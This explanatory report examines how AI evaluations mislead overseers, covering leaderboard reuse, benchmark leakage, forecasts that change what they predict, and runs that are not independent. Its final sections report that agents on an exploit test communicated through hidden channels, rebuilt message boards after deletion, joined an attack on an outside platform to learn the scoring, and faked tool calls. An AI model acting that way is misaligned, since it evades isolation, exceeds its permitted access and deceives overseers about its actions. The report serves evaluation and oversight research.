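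Few submissions can set a record when there is only one ranking, but more can when there are many, because a model can be the new best on one ranking without being better overall. Suppose three models arrive in turn, with failure rates on two criteria of 10 and 90 per cent, 40 and 40 per cent, and 90 and 10 per cent. The second beats the first if the criteria count equally, and the third beats both if only the second criterion counts.

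Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a small enough fixed error and failure probability, the number of observations must be at least

c · (log k + min(√k, e^(cd)))

where c is a constant they do not calculate. The proof turns the leaderboard into a machine for answering arbitrary questions. The developer prepares a series of models, each of which will be the best so far, by a clear margin, under some weighting. To ask a question about the hidden data, the developer lets the answer shift the next model's score slightly, by too little to stop it winning. The leaderboard has to report that score, and so gives the answer. The length of such a series can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

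When the number of criteria, d, is fixed, the number of observations needed still grows only with log k. But once d reaches a constant multiple of log k and users may choose any weighting of the criteria, the number needed is on the order of √k, and the Ladder loses its advantage. This is true even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner and gives no score. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, d has to be on the order of k before that many observations are needed.

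Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks, with five to ten criteria each. Their programs sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then combined the best of these random rules by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard showed a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. The other showed a submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on all of them. The final program came first on the reused questions in 48.5 per cent of trials with the first version and 95.2 per cent with the second, but it never came first on held-out questions.

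These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than a developer would openly make. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

### How much overfitting reuse has caused

Early evidence suggested that reusing a test did little harm. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for years. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, report that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 per cent on the new ImageNet test, but that the models kept their ranking. Researchers attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. Another 2019 study, of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, found little serious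 overfitting.

The preserved rankings are only partly reassuring to an overseer who wants to know a failure rate, because the old accuracy figures were too high for the new images, whatever caused the drop.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of reuse by training 36,000 image and text models. For each of 40 combinations of model design and task, they tried 30 random settings and picked the best on either a separate validation set or the test set. Picking on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by up to 2.8 points on small language tasks. When the settings for every design were picked this way, only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings changed places. When this was done for only one design at a time, 18 of the 40 gained at least one place. This is a mild form of reuse, because no setting depends on the score of an earlier one.

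Bertran and colleagues studied a more adaptive developer, an AI agent that ran its own experiments on eight datasets. It trained up to several hundred models per dataset, seeing only a validation score after each. Scores on validation data and on unseen data stayed close together throughout. The researchers think this is because good strategies are short. They summarised the agent's strategies in at most 32 tokens, too few to record the quirks of thousands of test items, and gave each summary to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation results. The fresh agent came within 5 per cent of the original performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

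The same agents overfitted badly when they could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on unseen data. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so such a failure is a useful warning sign of overfitting but not proof of it.

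Commercial leaderboards give developers stronger reasons to select for luck. On Chatbot Arena, people compared answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

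Two identical copies of one model, submitted to test the effect of selection alone, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary chance variation. If Meta's 27 versions had been identical, with independent errors of that size, the best would have scored about 20 points too high on average. The versions presumably differed, so some of the gain from picking the best was probably real, but the published score is not enough to work out how much.

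### Choosing by a test and training on it

If a developer uses test scores only to choose among systems, the guarantee weakens but still holds, as long as someone can count the possible choices. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer trains a system on the test. Suppose a system fails once in 100 inputs, and a test of 2,995 inputs finds about 30 failures. The developer trains the system to handle those 30 inputs correctly, and nothing else about its behaviour changes. It now passes the whole test, and the rule of three gives a failure rate below one in 1,000, but the system still fails on about one in 100 new inputs.

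More test items would not help if the system can memorise the answers. With n yes-or-no questions, it could be any of 2ⁿ systems, one for each possible answer key. Setting N = 2ⁿ in the error formula gives an error of at least 0.59 for every n, which is too large to be useful for a failure rate.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for test questions in the training data of four openly available base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model questions from 20 benchmarks and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a question as leaked if the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer when neither was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of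 HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. These figures are lower limits on leakage, since a model may have seen questions that it did not reproduce.

When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The new ranking is not a fair measure of ability either, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE's adjusted score was 17 per cent, but only 20 per cent of the questions had not leaked. It got about 86 per cent of those right, compared with 91 per cent overall. It may still have memorised some of the leaked questions, which makes its original score unreliable, but nobody can work out the right score from these data.

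Developers can also train on material that resembles a test but doesn't include its questions. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on a test that resembles Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. A high score may then accurately predict performance on new questions of the same kind but be a poor predictor of performance in other uses.

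Small changes to a test can expose both problems. DeepSWE is a set of programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8 per cent of the original tasks and 68.0 per cent of the altered ones, though the altered tasks may be harder. Stronger evidence comes from another coding test. On 9 of its 63 tasks, the same model stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden grading code, while its predecessor did so on one.

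### A procedure for reusing tests

An overseer who expects a developer to come back with new versions can limit the damage in advance:

1. Write new test items or draw them from recent use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 38.2 per cent of the benchmarks it reviewed reused earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that models have seen the items in training. The 500 tasks in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* come from issues in public code projects, where the fixes are often public too.
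2. Divide the items at random into three sets. The developer may use the first freely and gets a limited number of results from the second. The third stays sealed until the final test.
3. Keep the second and third sets away from the developer. A company that serves its own model receives every prompt sent to it, so the overseer should run the tests on a copy outside the company's control or treat each item as disclosed once used.
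4. Fix the number of results and their form before testing starts. Twenty pass-or-fail answers allow 2²⁰ histories. For an error of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, this raises Hoeffding's count from 18,445 to about 87,800. If the developer needs exact scores, the overseer can add noise or release only clear improvements.
5. Draw a fresh sealed set for each final attempt, and divide δ among the attempts. Fresh data alone do not prevent selection. If a developer submits 20 versions that each fail once in 1,000 inputs, and each faces a new test of 2,995 inputs, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Allowing for 20 attempts takes 5,989 clean observations in each.
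6. Log every version tested, every result released and every decision that used one, including for versions the developer abandoned. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish all scores permanently and cap private versions, for example at three at a time. If the log has gaps, nobody can count the attempts or the possible histories, and the overseer should certify the system only on fresh inputs drawn after the developer has committed to a final version.

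## When outputs or predictions change what happens next

An overseer's forecast can be wrong even when the test inputs are fresh and secret, because the system's outputs, or the forecast itself, change what happens next. This *self-influence* takes three forms, and each breaks a different assumption behind the standard guarantees.

- **Outputs shape later inputs.** An agent reads notes it wrote last week, users change what they ask after seeing earlier answers, and text written by a model ends up on websites and in training data. Tests made before release then no longer come from the same source as later use. If the outputs become training data, the system does not stay fixed either.
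- **Predictions or verdicts change the system or its users.** A developer who hears that a model will probably fail may add a filter. Observing and predicting then alter what the overseer observes.
- **Runs affect one another.** One agent leaves a file that another agent finds, so the observations are not independent.

### Forecasts that change the rate they predict

Suppose an overseer publishes a forecast f of how often a chatbot gives in when users press it for forbidden content. A higher forecast attracts more determined users, and the true rate is

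p = 0.3 + 0.5f

Suppose that publishing a forecast f of how often a system produces some output changes the actual rate to 0.3 + 0.5f. Publishing nothing has the same effect as forecasting zero, so an overseer who watches silently will measure a rate of 0.3, however many observations they make. But publishing 0.3 raises the rate to 0.45, and publishing 0.45 raises it to 0.525. The only forecast that is still right after publication is 0.6, where f = 0.3 + 0.5f, and this is twice the rate the silent overseer measures.

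Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. In the chatbot example, the stable forecast is 0.6.

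An overseer can look for the stable forecast by repeatedly publishing a forecast, measuring the resulting rate, and publishing that rate as the next forecast. For a single rate and squared error, this converges if any change in the forecast moves the rate by at most some fixed fraction of that change, with the fraction below 1. In the example the fraction is one half, so each round halves the distance to 0.6, and the sixth published forecast, 0.591, is within 0.01 of it. If the rate were 1 − f instead, the stable forecast would be 0.5, but an overseer who started at 0.3 would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

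For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence if

L < γ/β

Here L limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The shift is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss function's curvature is at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error on a single rate, γ and β are equal, so the condition is L < 1. The proof also requires γ to be positive and β to be finite. If any of these conditions is not met, the process can fail to converge.

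A stable forecast can still be a bad one. In the chatbot example, a forecast f has an average squared error of 0.30 − 0.1f, which is 0.24 for the stable forecast and 0.20 for a forecast of 1. A forecaster rewarded for low squared error would therefore do best to predict that the chatbot always gives in, which would make it give in 80 per cent of the time. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable point converge to the model with the largest error. If the behaviour is harmful, users may be best off with no forecast, since the rate then stays at 30 per cent.

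Repeated re-estimation also needs wider error margins than an ordinary test. Each estimate includes its own round's sampling error, plus the effect of the previous round's error on the rate. If the rate moves by a fraction b of any change in the forecast, the variance of the estimate settles at about 1/(1 − b²) times the usual value. An ordinary 95 per cent interval then contains the stable forecast about 91 per cent of the time when b is 0.5, and about 61 per cent of the time when b is 0.9.

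In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding correction for models with many parameters. In their experiments, ordinary confidence intervals could contain the stable point much less often than their stated confidence level implies. One experiment used a language-model router whose choices determined which responses it later learned from.

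### When no published forecast is right

Suppose a system acts if and only if the overseer publishes a probability below one half that it will act. The correct forecast would then have been 1 whenever the overseer published a number below one half, and 0 otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues use this example to show that a stable forecast may not exist. If the overseer re-estimates the forecast after each response, it alternates between 1 and 0. The forecast with the smallest squared error is one half, which is wrong by one half every time.

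The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this kind of feedback made economic forecasting hopeless, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) argues that a self-consistent forecast exists as long as outcomes depend continuously on predictions. When the forecast is 0, the true rate must be at least 0, and when the forecast is 1, the true rate must be at most 1. If the rate changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the two must therefore be equal somewhere. The contrary system has no such forecast because its rate jumps from 1 to 0.

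Jumps like this are common because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predictions fall below a cutoff get extra help, and students' chances of graduating jump at that cutoff.

Safety rules can have the same effect. Suppose a system fails once in 100 outputs, or once in 10,000 with an extra filter, and the developer turns on the filter only if the overseer publishes a forecast failure rate above one in 1,000. If the forecast is one in 100, the developer turns on the filter and the forecast is a hundred times too high; if it is one in 10,000, the developer leaves the filter off and the forecast is a hundred times too low. No single forecast can be right, but the overseer can publish the rates with and without the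 filter, which will both be correct whatever the developer does.

### Why Bayesian updating does not solve the problem

The total-error bounds for Bayesian prediction require the true system to be on the overseer's list of candidates. Suppose the list contains every fixed rate from 0 to 1, all equally likely at the start. After the system acts s times in n observations, the overseer's forecast is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

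Against the contrary system, the first forecast is 1/2 and the system does not act. The second is 1/3 and it acts, the third is 1/2 and it does not, and the fourth is 2/5 and it acts. The forecasts approach 1/2, and the overseer becomes more and more certain that the system behaves like a fair coin. Yet anyone who sees the forecast can predict every action. If the overseer notices the alternation and adds it to the list, the forecasts become confident and the system breaks the pattern. As in Putnam's argument against computable predictors, the total error grows without limit.

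The overseer could expand the list to include systems that react to forecasts. But the forecasts depend on what is on the list, so this definition is circular. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids the circularity with an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?". The program may itself query the device. If the probability is exactly p, the device may answer at random.

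*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a program that queries a device about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. The device is consistent only if it answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the boundary at which the device may answer at random. This works because the program receives only a random yes or no, not the number one half.

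Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses such a device to define a Bayesian predictor that belongs to its own list of candidates. The list also contains every system whose output probabilities a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. An exact threshold does not bring the contradiction back, because a program that reads a forecast to ever more decimal places may never find out whether it is exactly one half or slightly less. If K is the length in bits of the program that turns forecasts into the system's behaviour, a forecaster who knew that behaviour would beat the predictor by a total of at most

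(K + C) · ln 2

where C is a constant and the error is measured as Σ −ln qₜ, as in the earlier Bayesian bounds. Kusum also proves that the predictor can learn a rule for labelling inputs even if somebody hostile chooses the inputs. An overseer in that position would not need a model of how users react to earlier answers in order to predict the next one.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that reflective oracles are not computable. A program can approximate one by revising its answers indefinitely, but it can never determine which answers are final. The theory proves that consistent prediction is possible in principle even when systems react to forecasts, but it doesn't give an overseer a method to use.

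### What an overseer can do about a forecast's effects

The simplest remedy is to withhold the forecast. The silent rate of 0.3 is right as long as nobody reacts to it, and the overseer can deposit the forecast with a third party to prove later that it was accurate. However, nobody can use a forecast that is kept secret. If the developer restricts the chatbot because of it, users may guess what it said.

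The overseer can also randomise what they publish. Against the contrary system, publishing 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability makes it act half the time. The average squared error is then 0.2601, while the best fixed forecast for the same outcomes, 0.5, scores 0.25. Moving the two numbers closer to one half makes this gap as small as the overseer likes. Farina and Perdomo call this kind of mixture performatively stable, and they prove that an overseer can find one however people respond to forecasts. The overseer runs any method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then chooses at random among the models it produced. A single stable model may not exist, and even when it does, finding it can belong to a class of problems with no known fast method.

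Randomising requires the overseer to publish many times. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number of models the overseer must deploy to the order of d · ln(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted gap in average loss. They prove that no method can do much better for small ε. For a list of 20 rates and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 92 publications, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With squared error, the number of observations is on the order of d/ε, or only about 2,000. They note that a large social media company might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At 30 publications a year, 92 would take about three years.

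A randomised forecast is also right only on average. Each forecast in the example is still wrong by about one half, and a regulator could hardly defend a safety verdict that depended on a coin toss. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, in a certain sense, but shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

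The most informative remedy is to estimate how the rate responds to the forecast. Suppose the overseer of the chatbot shows a forecast of 0 to one group of users and 1 to another, and knows that the rate changes linearly with the forecast. Finding the stable forecast to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 14,000 observations in each group, or 28,000 in total. Estimating a fixed rate of 0.6 with the same precision and confidence would take about 9,200. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7, which mislead users less, the total rises to about 36,500. Gao, Wen and colleagues also make small changes to the deployed model to estimate how strongly the data respond.

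This method cannot reveal a curve or a jump from only two points, and users in different groups may compare what they were told. If the overseer shows one forecast in March and another in April, drift from outside causes can look like a response to the forecasts. Showing the two forecasts to random groups in the same week separates the effects. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, note that real changes are rarely due only to the model or only to the outside world, and study learning methods under both at once.

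### Systems that change their own inputs

A system's outputs can change its inputs even if nobody publishes a forecast. A recommender judged by how well it predicts users' clicks can improve by learning what users like. It can also improve by making their tastes more predictable, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such a change can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted.

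Krueger and colleagues built a small prediction task in which a wrong answer made the next round easier. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then added an outer process that trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this process, learners often gave the wrong answer, although the measure of success was the same. A developer who changes only the training method can therefore change whether a system alters its own inputs.

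Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose readers became more interested in whatever topics it showed them, and used it more or less depending on how much they liked the top article. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The outer process made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers faster. These effects were built into the simulation, so the results do not show how strong the effects are in real services. But if a real recommender works this way, its accuracy after six months is measured on the readers it has kept, and is weak evidence of how well it would serve the original ones.

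People and organisations can also adapt to a system in ways its developer never intended. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use the term *endogenous non-stationarity* to mean that deploying a system changes how its environment responds to it. They distinguish adaptation by people, by institutions and by other AI systems. In one of their scenarios, radiologists who rely on an AI system lose the skill to catch its errors, and the system then learns from their confirmations. If an overseer also relied on those radiologists to judge the system, its measured error rate would fall as their skills faded.

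Trivedi and colleagues offer an argument and examples but do not measure how large such effects are. Their main criticism of fixed benchmarks still applies to any test made before release, because users, competitors and regulators adapt to the system while test questions do not. An overseer could measure the system's own effect after release by comparing its users with a randomly chosen group who do not yet have access. This delays access for some people, and the comparison fails if the two groups influence each other.

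### What one long history can hide

Watching a system for a long time may not reveal everything it does if its early outputs have lasting effects. Suppose an agent repeatedly has to decide whether to ask permission before deleting a file. Each time, it picks a past decision at random from its memory, repeats it, and adds the new decision to the memory. The memory starts with one example of asking and one of not asking.

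Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Each copy of the agent settles on a long-run share of decisions in which it asks, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An overseer who follows one copy for a million decisions may find that it asks 95 per cent of the time. That estimate will be right for that copy, but half of all copies will ask less than half the time.

Any two decisions by the same copy have a correlation of one third, so by the effective sample size formula, one copy's history, however long, is worth at most three independent observations of how copies behave on average. Monitoring for changes will not help, because the copy's behaviour soon stops changing.

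Processes of this kind are *nonergodic*, which means that possibilities may occur in different proportions in one history than across many. In *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, Li (2026) distinguishes this from change over time, since a process can be nonergodic even if its probabilities never change. Li also describes a separate problem that arises when the history depends on the agent's choices. Two situations may lead to the same result if the agent waits but different results if it acts. An agent that always waits cannot learn from its history that the situations differ.

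The overseer can fix this by resetting the agent after each history, so that each complete history counts as one observation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one history in 100 develops a dangerous habit, the overseer needs 299 fresh histories in which no such habit develops. If habits take 100 runs to form, that means 29,900 runs. At the earlier estimate of $8 per run, these would cost about $239,000, compared with about $2,400 for 299 single runs. Short histories would be cheaper, but they show only how a new agent behaves.

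A reset also restores only what the overseer controls, such as the agent's memory and files. Nobody can reset the users, the text already on the web, or other models that have learned from the system's outputs, so the overseer has only one history of these. As a partial substitute, Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners through separate copies of an environment so that no learner benefits later from the changes it makes. This mostly worked in the small tasks but not in the simulated news service. It also assumes that the copies do not influence one another.

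### When runs influence one another

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated. They all installed software from the same internal repository, where they found they could leave messages by creating directories with meaningful names. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

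The spread of the attack shows that the agents were far from independent. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. If an overseer counted 480 participants and treated the 533 agents as independent observations, the exact 95 per cent interval for the participation rate would run from about 87 to 92 per cent. That interval describes only how agents on this board reacted to this discovery. For estimating how often such a batch of agents attacks an outside company, the whole incident is closer to a single observation.

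By the effective sample size formula, 1,200 runs are equivalent to about 92 independent ones if the correlation between agents is 0.01, and to about 10 if it is 0.1. Correlation also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If 1,200 independent agents do nothing wrong, the overseer can rule out a failure rate above one in 400. But if the agents always act together, the same result counts as one observation and rules out only rates above 95 per cent.

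Communication can also raise the failure rate. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way to attack. Among 1,200 isolated agents, an average of 1.2 will find one. There is a 70 per cent chance that at least one agent does, and if any discovery spreads to 90 per cent of the group, the average number of attackers rises to about 755. An overseer who tested 299 agents in isolation would see no attack 74 per cent of the time.

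The agents' test scores were not independent either. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some of their runs crashed as a result. METR found that about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and expects that some errors by these readers remain, so the details are less certain than the overall findings.

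### Checking that runs are isolated

Deleting the messages did not isolate the agents. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared repository that an earlier group had used to communicate, erasing everything the group had written. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had set up two more message boards. Resetting individual agents would not have isolated them either, because a reset returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, where it could find them again.

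An overseer can check for isolation in several ways:

1. List every service that two runs can both reach, including software repositories, caches, logs and outside websites. Write a random string to each from one run, and search for it from another. This takes only a few runs, but it misses any channel the overseer didn't think of. METR found that agents had also communicated through labels on stored files and through requests for web pages with invented names.
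2. Run the same tasks in several separate batches and compare the number of failures. If independent runs fail 10 per cent of the time, a batch of 100 will typically have 10 failures, give or take 3. Batches with 0 and 45 failures suggest that the runs influence one another or share some other cause. This check needs many batches, and cannot detect an influence that has not yet caused failures.
3. Give every run its own copy of each service, or run the agents one at a time and erase the shared services in between. Separate copies cost more to set up and store. Running agents in sequence takes far longer: 299 runs of two days each would take 598 days.

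Testing agents in isolation gives a valid count of observations if they will also work in isolation after release. If they will share services, the overseer has to test whole groups, and each group counts as one observation. Ruling out an attack rate of one group in 100 would take clean tests of 299 separate groups. With 1,200 agents in each, that is 358,800 runs, or about $2.9 million at $8 per run. Smaller groups are cheaper to test but can give false reassurance. In the example where each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making the discovery, the chance that at least one agent makes it is 70 per cent in a group of 1,200 but only 1 per cent in a group of 10.
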